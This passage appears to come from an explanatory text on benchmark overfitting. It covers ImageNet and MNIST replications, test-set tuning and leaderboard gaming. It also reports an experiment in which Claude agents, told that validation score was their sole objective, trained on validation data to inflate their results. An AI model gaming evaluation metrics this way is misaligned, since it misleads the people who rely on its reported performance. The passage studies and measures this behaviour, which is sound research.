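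Wu denied cheating. He read the limit as applying to each person, which by his count allowed the paper's five authors about 260 submissions. Over the organisers' 24 weeks, his reading would allow about 240, still more than the 200 they counted. But it would not allow 40 submissions in five days, and Wu admitted that the team had twice sent more than ten in a week. Five people also had no obvious need for 30 accounts. *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport*, a 2015 blog post, found his explanation plausible and distinguished extra submissions made to learn about a model from those made to game the contest. That distinction matters for judging Wu, but the effect on the score depends only on how the team used the results.

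### What 200 tries could gain

The ImageNet organizers named two ways extra submissions help a team. It can submit many slightly different versions and report the one that scores highest by chance, or it can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further.

The gain from luck is easy to estimate. If a model's true error is 4.6%, its measured error on 100,000 images varies by chance with a standard deviation of

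√(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000) ≈ 0.066 percentage points.

The best of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations from the mean. If Baidu's team had submitted 200 equally good models with unrelated errors, the one with the best score would therefore have looked about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's claimed lead over Google was 0.24 points, so luck could explain most, but not all, of that lead.

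The real gain from luck was probably much smaller, because the versions were probably very similar. The final system averaged the predictions of six neural networks, and changing one network or its settings would leave most of the answers unchanged. If any two versions differed on only 1% of the images, with one right and the other wrong, the expected gain from picking the best of 200 would fall to about 0.06 points.

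Researchers can also use test scores to guide their work, and no simple calculation shows how much this lowers the measured error. But Baidu's error fell 1.4 points, from 5.98% in its first announcement to 4.58%. That is about eight times what a lucky pick could have contributed, so most of the progress was probably real. Google's result also looks sound, because *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports an error of 4.9% on the validation images and 4.82% on the hidden test images, a difference well within sampling error.

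### New images from the old sources

Baidu's 200 submissions were a small part of ImageNet's reuse. Most papers both tuned and tested their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels were public. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues investigated how this had affected the scores. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

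For CIFAR-10, the researchers built a new test set of 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the images, a job that paid students had done for the original.

For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Like ImageNet's makers, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers mixed some of the original validation images into the grids to estimate the originals' selection frequencies. They then chose ten new images per class with a similar spread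 of frequencies, 10,000 images in total.

Every model they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are for top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess. These are some of the models:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
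| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

On new test images, the best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level the winning system reached on the old images in 2013. This six-point drop makes claims that models had overtaken people look weaker, since Baidu's claimed advantage over humans was only half a point.

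### Why the drop points to harder images

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two scores into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptive overfitting + effect of distribution shift + sampling error.

Sampling error is at most about one point with 10,000 images, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop. The other two parts cannot be separated for any single model. Comparing models from different years helps, because later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same images and so should be more overfitted to them.

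If adaptive overfitting had produced much of the later progress, accuracy on the new images would have levelled off while accuracy on the old ones kept rising. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The new ImageNet accuracy closely followed a straight line,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. CIFAR-10 is small enough for many groups to run large numbers of experiments, so the researchers had thought that its models might have overfitted more, but the results gave no sign of this.

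Harder images can produce a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), with Φ as in the boosting attack. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, all the accuracies fall by the same distance on the scale of Φ⁻¹. In percentage points, the strongest classifiers lose least because their skill far exceeds the difficulty of most images. A shift of 0.45 on that scale takes one model from 98.4% to 95.5% and another from 85.6% to 73%, which almost exactly matches the drops of the best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table.

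A uniform rise in difficulty fits the ImageNet results slightly less well. The same calculation gives a shift of about 0.31 for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and about 0.36 for PNASNet, the best model. PNASNet therefore lost one or two points more than a uniform rise would predict. This could be a sign of adaptive overfitting, or the new images could vary more in difficulty.

Recht and colleagues also tested how difficulty affects accuracy by choosing three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures. The set described so far had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and models scored an average of 11.8 points lower on it than on the old images. On a second set, with an average frequency of 0.85, the drop was only 3.2 points. On a third, containing the pictures that workers selected most often, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old images. All three sets had correct labels and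 the same source, but the choice among them changed accuracy by 14 points.

These experiments cannot rule out adaptive overfitting that raises every model's score equally. If reuse had added two points to the scores of old and new models alike, their order and the slope of the line would be unchanged. To detect this, researchers would need extra images drawn at random along with the original test set and then left unused for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such images for either benchmark.

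### A bias in the replacement images

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a flaw in how the new images had been matched to the old. With only about ten workers per picture, the measured selection frequency, or share of workers who selected the picture, is noisy. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the confusing pictures, but the fresh Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same result to have scored above its true selection frequency by chance.

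Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins have the same record as coins with heads on both sides, but they are still fair.

When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Earlier measurements of 71% and 73% had made the new images look slightly easier. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the mismatch accounts for 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 (±1.5) points may come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the images, or both.

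Their correction also weakens one part of the original argument. By their estimate, the slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Gains on the old images still carry over to new ones at about one for one, but no longer clearly at more than that. At the low end of the margin, 0.92, about 8% of the gains between models would disappear on new images.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had used for 25 years, allowed a better-controlled test. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them from the American government's original handwriting collection. The image processing was undocumented, so Yadav and Bottou refined their version by trial and error until their reconstructed training digits matched the official ones almost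 pixel for pixel.

No developer could have tuned a model on the lost digits, and they came from the same preparation as the official test set. The researchers trained a range of models on the standard training set and scored them on both:

| Method | Error, official 10,000 digits | Error, recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
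| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model, a combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method had a higher error rate on the recovered digits, but their ranking hardly changed. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, and they were nearly tied on both sets. Yadav and Bottou conclude that test sets do wear out, but that the problem is "far less severe than feared" and changes in the data are a much greater danger.

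Adaptive overfitting may not explain all of this modest rise. The sampling margin for an error of 1% on 10,000 digits is about 0.2 points, so chance could explain several of the gaps. If the official digits happened to be slightly easy, every method would have a lower error on them, so the fact that all the gaps are in the same direction adds little evidence of overfitting. The official set was also not a fully random sample, since nearly half of it came from only 48 writers.

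Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking of models to pairing, the extra precision that comes from comparing models on the same questions. In their example, one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The second corrects 40 of the first one's errors and adds 10 of its own. Even if this were one of 4,545 planned comparisons, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to tell the two models apart. The calculation assumes the comparisons were fixed in advance, so it does not by itself explain why adaptive comparisons also held up.

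### Models that make the same mistakes

Another explanation is that the models are similar. Mania and colleagues compared pairs of the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with these accuracies made independent mistakes. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on another 4.7%, so nearly a third of the test set did not distinguish between any of them.

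Similarity between models reduces overfitting because their test scores tend to be wrong by similar amounts. Suppose the test set happens to contain too many pictures that one model classifies correctly. A second model that gets nearly the same pictures right is overestimated by nearly the same amount, so testing it adds little to the chance that some score will be badly wrong. The ordinary union bound still adds the full risk for each new model. Mania and colleagues' refined bound accounts for the overlap and allows about four times as many models at the same accuracy and confidence, which raises the earlier figure of 257,397 to about a million.

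Those counts are for models chosen before anyone sees a score. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps in the adaptive case if a small enough collection of models can represent all those a developer might have ended up with. They do not show that human researchers meet this condition.

They did measure similarity in an automated search that adapted its choice of network designs for CIFAR-10. The search's top 20 designs had an average accuracy of 96.9% and matched one another on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been unrelated. At that level of similarity, the refined bound allows 12 times as many models as the ordinary one. A search can therefore try thousands of variants without producing very different answers. Similarity also leaves room for progress, since two models that match on 85% of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

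### A thousand possible labels

ImageNet's 1,000 classes protect it in a different way. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) studies how much an attacker can learn about hidden labels from accuracy scores alone.

With two classes, a wrong answer reveals the right one, so the boosting attack can flip its bad lists, but with 1,000 classes a wrong answer rules out only one label. The scores of random lists also vary much less with more classes. On 50,000 images with two classes, a random list's score typically differs from the average by about 112 images, or 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, a random list gets about 50 images right on average, and the typical difference is about 7 images, or 0.014 percentage points. Each score therefore carries much less information about the labels. Feldman and colleagues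 prove that, for attackers who start with no knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

Real developers do start with knowledge, because they have a model that is already good. Feldman and colleagues therefore gave their attack the predictions of a standard network with 75.1% accuracy on the 50,000 public images, and let it make 5,200 submissions:

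- The attack raised the score by 0.42 points when it used the network's predictions as a starting guess for every image.
- It gained 1.44 points when it concentrated on the 10,000 images about which the network was least confident.
- It gained 3.0 points when, for those images, it also chose only between the network's two most likely labels.

The last version did best because it turned a 1,000-class problem into a two-class one. An attacker with a good model can therefore remove much of the protection that comes from having many classes, but Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning developer is unlikely to do something this elaborate by accident. At a limit of two submissions a week per account, the attack would take 50 years with one account and less than two years with 30.

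ImageNet's many classes cannot fully explain why its rankings held, because rankings also held on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which have only ten classes each. It may also have helped that researchers reacted mainly to clear improvements, much as the Ladder does. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour this explanation over the idea that standard methods produce only a limited range of models, and both could be true. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explores a related explanation based on how briefly a model can be described.

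### How far the rankings hold

The same pattern appeared on later datasets whose images differed more from ImageNet's. Freiesleben and Zezulka review two of these alternatives, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which accuracy was much lower but the ranking of models was stable. In the ImageNot study, researchers trained six well-known model designs on the new images and found that each improved on the last by about as much as it had on ImageNet. The progress these designs brought therefore did not depend on ImageNet's particular photographs.

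Faulty labels limit what ImageNet scores can show about the strongest models. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models with new labels that allowed for this. The original score predicted the new one well among the weaker half of the models, but less well among the stronger ones. Judged by the new labels, several of the latest models were even more accurate than the original ImageNet labels. Some of these models' remaining "errors" are correct answers that the benchmark marks wrong, so a higher score no longer reliably means better recognition.

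Very small leads are also unreliable. PNASNet was 0.4 points ahead of NASNet-A on the old images, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones, where NASNet-A was listed first. A model with a clear lead on the old ImageNet images usually kept it on new ones, although the accuracy of both models fell by more than ten points. Baidu's 4.58% error rate was clearly better than the 6.66% that won the 2014 contest, but its 0.24-point lead over Google was too small to show whose system was better.

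## Tuning on the test set: experiments with researchers' habits and with AI agents

In most ImageNet papers, researchers tuned their models on the same images they used for their final scores, breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found this habit in the published code of several influential models. They also trained 36,000 models to find out how much it raises scores and whether it changes which model ranks first.

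### How a validation set becomes a test set

The habit often begins when a benchmark's organisers withhold the test labels, so the validation set is the only held-back data that researchers can score at any time. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, comes with example code that scores an ImageNet model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The code for DeiT and MAE, two image models from Facebook's researchers, labels the validation images as the "test" set in its output.

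Language researchers did much the same with GLUE, a group of nine tests of language understanding. The main GLUE results for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, followed the rules, although Fregonara and colleagues cite BERT as an example of this practice. *BERT* (2018) reports that Google's researchers trained the model on each task with four learning rates and used the validation set to choose one. Training the larger version was sometimes unstable on small tasks, so they restarted it several times and kept the run with the best validation score. They then sent each of the two finished models once to GLUE's server, which scored it on the hidden test set. They did report validation scores for side experiments, such as removing one part of the training method.

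*RoBERTa* (2019) reports how Facebook's improved version of BERT scored on both the validation set and the hidden test set. For validation, the researchers tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) on each task. They used the validation set to decide when to stop training, then reported the median of five runs on the same set. RoBERTa had the best validation scores on all nine tasks and the best test scores on four. The test comparison included different models, so this difference does not prove overfitting.

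Some later papers left out the hidden test set. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) copies BERT's way of choosing learning rates and restarts, but reports validation scores as its GLUE results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) likewise tries four learning rates and reports the best score on the validation set.

Researchers usually report the learning rates they tried, but other choices easily go unrecorded. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Picking the best seed, checkpoint or stopping point is also tuning, even if the researcher thinks of it as rerunning a program.

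In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on GLUE tasks, changing only the random seed. On four tasks, their best run clearly beat the published validation results for the same model, and the best score had not fully levelled off after hundreds of runs. High scores by luck are more likely when the validation set is small. RTE, a GLUE task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, has only 277 validation examples, so one answer changes the score by 0.36 points. If RoBERTa's researchers scored the model after each pass through the training data, they had 60 scores to choose from for every seed, from six combinations of settings and ten passes each.

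### The Delft experiment

Fregonara and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a model from the same set of candidates. They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified version of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. Besides RTE, these were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On each benchmark they tested eight architectures, or model designs, in 30 runs each. A run had four steps:

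1. The researchers divided the data afresh into training, validation and test sets.
2. They drew 30 random configurations, each with its own hyperparameters and seed.
3. They trained one model per configuration and scored it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. They picked the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.

This makes 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 models per benchmark, or 36,000 in total. The overfitting gap of a run is

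Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test),

where A is accuracy, D_test is the test set, λ_test is the configuration with the best test score and λ_val is the one with the best validation score. Suppose one configuration scores 70% on the validation set and 67% on the test set, and another scores 68% and 69%. Validation tuning picks the first and reports 67%. Test tuning picks the second and reports 69%, so the gap is two points.

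The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same pool, so neither was a better guide to a model's true accuracy. The two rules should therefore pick equally good models on average, and the average gap should be entirely inflation. Results on the 2,000 fresh CIFAR-10 images from the replication study are consistent with this. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%.

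Test tuning raised the average score in all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. This is unsurprising, because no configuration beats the best test score, so the gap cannot be negative. The size of the gap is more informative. The table averages the published results over the eight architectures, and its noise column gives the typical standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across runs.

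| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gap in points | Range across architectures | Run-to-run noise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.25 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.9 |

The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, which had by far the largest test set, and largest on RTE, which had the smallest. In 35 of the 40 combinations, it was smaller than the run-to-run noise. This is only partly reassuring, because noise can raise or lower a score and shrinks when researchers average over more runs, whereas tuning on the test set always raises it.

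Luck alone could have produced larger gaps. If the 30 configurations in a run had been equally good and had made unrelated mistakes, the best test score would have been about two standard deviations too high. On RTE that is roughly four points, more than twice the observed gap. Real configurations differ in quality, and a clearly better one tends to score highest on both the validation and test sets. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs had no gap, almost always because both rules selected the same configuration.

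Tuning on the test set also inflates scores far less than training on it. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test examples, accuracy reached 98.9% to 100%. Tuning on the test set closed at most 9.6% of the gap between the validation-tuned score and that ceiling.

### Same ranking, unless only one team does it

When every model was tuned on the test set, the average scores rose by similar amounts and the rankings hardly changed. The order of the eight architectures stayed the same on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models swapped places in each ranking, but their scores had differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points respectively, well within the noise. The top-ranked model did not change on any of the five benchmarks.

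These rankings average 30 runs, and published results often use far fewer. Within a single run, tuning on the test set instead of the validation set reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the experiment with a new split and new configurations reordered about twice as many, between 2.5 and 7.2 pairs, even when all tuning used the validation set. A leaderboard based on single runs is therefore unreliable for ranking close rivals, whether entrants tune on the validation set or the test set.

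The result was very different when one model was tuned on the test set and its seven rivals were not. In that case, 18 of the 40 models would have overtaken at least one rival. BERT would have risen from fifth to third on RTE. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, the runner-up would have taken first place without being a better model.

The experiment also gave every architecture the same 30 attempts. A laboratory that runs a thousand attempts will usually find a configuration that scores higher by luck than one that runs ten, so test tuning probably favours rich laboratories when the number of attempts differs. Fregonara and colleagues raised the number to 100 for one MNIST-1D network, with 10,000 examples in each set, and the gap stayed small relative to the noise, but they did not test unequal numbers of attempts.

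Their method, random search, is also a mild form of tuning. It draws all the configurations without looking at any scores, so only the final choice depends on the test set. For 30 models fixed in advance and 509 examples, the union bound already limits the error to 8.3 points. Bayesian optimisation, a common alternative, uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a comparison on 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimisation overfitted the validation data more than random search did, although its models were slightly better on the test set.

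Schneider and colleagues' own subject is a different kind of damage, which can occur even when nobody touches the test set. A long search can replace a good configuration with a worse one that happens to suit the validation data. They call this overtuning, and measure it as

overtuning = test error of the final choice − lowest test error among all the configurations that led the search at some point.

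A reanalysis of records from seven large studies found no overtuning in about 60% of searches. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches that brought almost no improvement on the test set. Overtuning leaves the developer with a worse model, whereas inflated scores may not affect a ranking if everyone's scores are inflated equally.

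### Ten top-three places in drug research

A more determined search on a public test set can change rankings a great deal. Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) runs 22 leaderboards for models that predict a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). Drug developers want to know these properties before they pay for laboratory and animal tests.

Under TDC's *Leaderboard Guidelines*, entrants download the data, including the test set, calculate their own score and submit it through a form. They must average at least five runs, which reduces noise but doesn't prevent tuning on the test set. Nobody can tell from the submitted score how a team chose its model.

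Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tested how easy it was to game such a leaderboard. They built a model for each property by adding groups of chemical features one at a time, keeping those that improved the score, and then setting the hyperparameters with Bayesian optimisation. Both steps used only the training data in the honest version, but used the test data in the deliberately overfitted one.

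The honest models reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. The overfitted ones did so on 10, with five first places, three second places and two third places. The effect varied widely between properties:

| Predicted property | Best rank, honest tuning | Best rank, tuning on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by liver microsomes | 14 | 1 |
| Mutations in the Ames test | 10 | 1 |
| Processing by the enzyme CYP2D6 | 10 | 1 |
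| Liver injury | 16 | 2 |
| Breakdown by liver cells | 16 | 6 |
| Oral bioavailability | 21 | 21 |
| Distribution in the body | 11 | 13 |

These jumps are much larger than the one or two places that test tuning could gain in the Delft experiment. The drug models were ranked on longer leaderboards, where a small difference in score can move a model many places. Their search also adapted to the test data at every step, unlike random search.

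Koleiev and colleagues found the same fault in two real entries from one developer. The developer's code called the wrong function before tuning and reshuffled the entire dataset, so some test molecules ended up in the validation set. After the researchers corrected the error, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth. Nothing suggests that the developer meant to cheat, but the error gave both entries an advantage over rivals who had kept their test data separate.

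Tuning on the test set could not reproduce every kind of success. The model MapLight ranked in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards using the same chemical features for all of them, and its results mostly held up when the researchers reran it. Doing well on many tasks with the same features is harder to achieve by luck than ranking high on one. Several of the researchers work for Receptor.AI, which develops competing models, so they have an interest in showing that the leaderboards are unreliable. But their comparison of their own two versions doesn't depend on how they judged anyone else's work.

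### Why an honest researcher might give in

The Delft results show what a researcher stands to gain. Suppose one team enters RTE with RoBERTa and another with DeBERTa, a rival language model. With the average accuracies from the experiment, there are four possible outcomes:

| | RoBERTa's team tunes on validation data | RoBERTa's team tunes on test data |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa's team tunes on validation data | RoBERTa 73.6%, DeBERTa 73.1% | RoBERTa 74.9%, DeBERTa 73.1% |
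| DeBERTa's team tunes on test data | RoBERTa 73.6%, DeBERTa 74.7% | RoBERTa 74.9%, DeBERTa 74.7% |

Each team gets a higher score by tuning on the test set, whatever the other team does. If only DeBERTa's team does this, it takes first place. RoBERTa's team can protect its lead by doing the same. If both teams do it, RoBERTa still ranks first, as it would if both had followed the rules, but both published scores are more than a point too high.

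A team that suspects its rivals of tuning on the test set has a reason to do the same, because it could lose a place it deserves by staying honest and cannot check how others chose their models. Koleiev and colleagues write that a high rank can bring publication in a leading journal, grants, a better career and customers for a commercial model. Tuning on the test set carries a risk of exposure, but that risk is small when a paper describes only the final configuration.

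The temptation to tune on the test set is strongest when the set is small and the leading models' scores are close. On CIFAR-10, where the average gap was 0.12 points, only one of the eight models could have gained a place by tuning on the test set alone, compared with five on RTE.

An honest team could retune its rivals' models on validation data and compare them with its own under the same rules. This is fair but takes a lot of work, and readers may suspect the team of tuning its rivals' models carelessly. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers who tune on the test set should say so, so that others can compare models tuned the same way. Without such disclosure, they argue, a team that follows the rules has trouble publishing because it must compete with inflated scores.

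Disclosure would make comparisons fairer among teams that are open about their methods, but a team could still secretly tune on the test set and claim it tuned on the validation set. Scores would also still be inflated, which would mislead anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to use. A hidden test set that allows few submissions, like the one behind BERT's main results, removes more of the temptation because a team cannot tune on scores it never receives.

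### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Researchers have reused CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years without the large errors that the worst-case theory allows. One proposed explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. A good image classifier may take months of experiments to develop, but a specialist can often summarise it in a line or two by naming the type of network, its size and a few training settings. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

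The argument uses the union bound again. Suppose somebody who has never seen the validation data can rebuild the model from a description, and the description is one of M fixed in advance. Then the search can produce at most M different models, however many scores the developer looked at, so the margin of error is the same as for M models fixed in advance.

This is hard to test on people because they cannot forget the scores they have seen, but AI agents can start without any memory of them. For *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu of Amazon used copies of the language model Claude Opus as researchers on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying film reviews, recognising the pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, generating images and modelling text.

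One agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score. A second agent then condensed the explorer's best method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or word fragments). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some basic code, and had no access to the validation data or the explorer's code and notes. The researchers also kept a holdout set, hidden from all the agents, as the test set.

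The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets, so ordinary tuning caused no visible overfitting. The researchers checked the reproducers at 41 points where an explorer had set a new validation record. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Reproducers that received an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

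In one language modelling experiment, the researchers shortened the prompt further. Sixteen tokens were still enough to match the explorer, but with eight tokens the results were much worse. The shortest prompt left out the batch size and two details of the network's design.

These results support the explanation, but the mathematical guarantee for the prompts is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin for 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points. The true risk is probably much lower, because the simple bound counts every possible prompt and most of them are gibberish that no agent would write. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, so the explorer's model might still be overfitted.

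### One bit of feedback per model

A second experiment gave a much stronger guarantee by limiting what the explorer could learn. After each attempt, the explorer received only one bit, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This reveals even less than the original Ladder, which publishes a rounded score after an improvement.

The researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. They fixed both limits in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. An explorer that has just made its j-th improvement can therefore have seen at most

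N_j = C(49, j − 1)

different patterns of feedback, where C(49, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 of the 49 later attempts. Each pattern leads to one model, so the union bound gives a margin of

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n).

Here n is the number of validation examples, and δ_j is the allowed chance of error for each improvement, which is 5% divided by seven. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement, when only one pattern is possible. It grows to 4.7 points at the seventh, when there are about 14 million patterns. The worst-case formula for 50 adaptive attempts with full scores gives a margin of 20.5 points.

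On all eight datasets, the explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues infer that the agents mostly chose between clearly different methods, so they had little need for exact scores. On the five classification datasets, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points. All the differences were within a tighter version of the bound, which allows for scores varying less when accuracy is far from 50%.

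This somewhat supports the idea that benchmarks stay reliable despite reuse because people respond mainly to clear improvements. The approach is also practical for a company that lets agents run thousands of experiments on its own data. The company would have to set the limits before starting, because choosing them after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee.

### When the agents could open the validation set

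The same agents overfitted heavily in a stress test. Bertran and colleagues let the explorers read the validation examples and their labels, and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation score. They also told the explorers that earlier agents had done very well, and urged them to keep pushing. In the main experiments, they had told the explorers to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide.

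Of the 102 checkpoints, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better, in relative terms, than their holdout result (for example, 80% accuracy on the validation set and 72% on the holdout set). The agents produced these gaps by training on the validation data, which goes well beyond choosing a lucky seed or stopping point. Some mixed validation examples into the training set, while others finished with a round of training on validation examples alone.

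The experiment cannot show how much the aggressive instruction contributed, because the agents' access changed at the same time. For five of the eight datasets, the researchers also made the validation set smaller, which makes overfitting easier. They cut CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200 and added noise to 10% of the labels. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would have to give it to agents that could still see only their scores, and change nothing else. Those agents might try many more seeds, or they might behave much as before.

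Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Short prompts could therefore help an organisation detect agents that have trained on validation data. The experiment is a less demanding test of the theory than it looks, because the reproducers could not have copied the explorers' main trick. They had no validation data and were instructed to ignore any advice to use it. It remains unclear whether short prompts would also expose the subtler overfitting that comes from thousands of honest attempts.

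The guarantees also assume that the agents knew nothing about the validation data beforehand. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the film reviews had been public for years before the experiment, and Claude may have seen some of the examples, or advice based on other people's scores on them, during training. Short prompts and one-bit feedback cannot block information that is already in the model. The gene expression data avoid the problem of previously seen examples, because the researchers generated them artificially, and the 32-token prompts worked at all four checkpoints on those data. For the other datasets, Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with examples collected after the model's training ended.

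## GSM8K: test questions in the training data

To keep training and test data apart, a developer has to know what the training data contain. A single search is enough to check the spam filter's 30,000 messages. A large language model, however, learns to predict the next token from trillions of tokens of text, more than anyone can read. Its developers collect most of this text automatically from the web, where benchmark makers also publish their questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in the training text. On ImageNet, the test images influenced which models researchers chose. Contamination has a more direct effect because the test questions help set the model's parameters.

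OpenAI published GSM8K online in 2021, including the answers. It has about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, 1,319 of which form the test set. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

### How a test question gets into the training data

If a problem like this is in the test set, it can reach the training data by several routes:

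- Somebody copies the benchmark file to another website, and a web crawler collects the copy.
- People discuss the problem. A forum post may quote only half of it but explain why the answer is 624.
- Somebody rewrites the problem so that Julia sends reports to two clients, or translates it into German. The numbers and the reasoning stay the same.
- A developer asks a language model to write thousands of new problems modelled on the test problems, and publishes them as a training set. Other developers download it without knowing where the problems came from.

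*BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on the shortcuts AI agents take in machine learning tasks, reviews earlier evidence that popular benchmarks have leaked through direct copies and derived datasets.

A developer can also prepare a model for GSM8K without leaked test questions by training it on many other word problems. GSM8K includes about 7,500 training problems for this purpose. This training is not contamination, but it can still distort a comparison with a model that was not trained this way.

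### What a search for copies can miss

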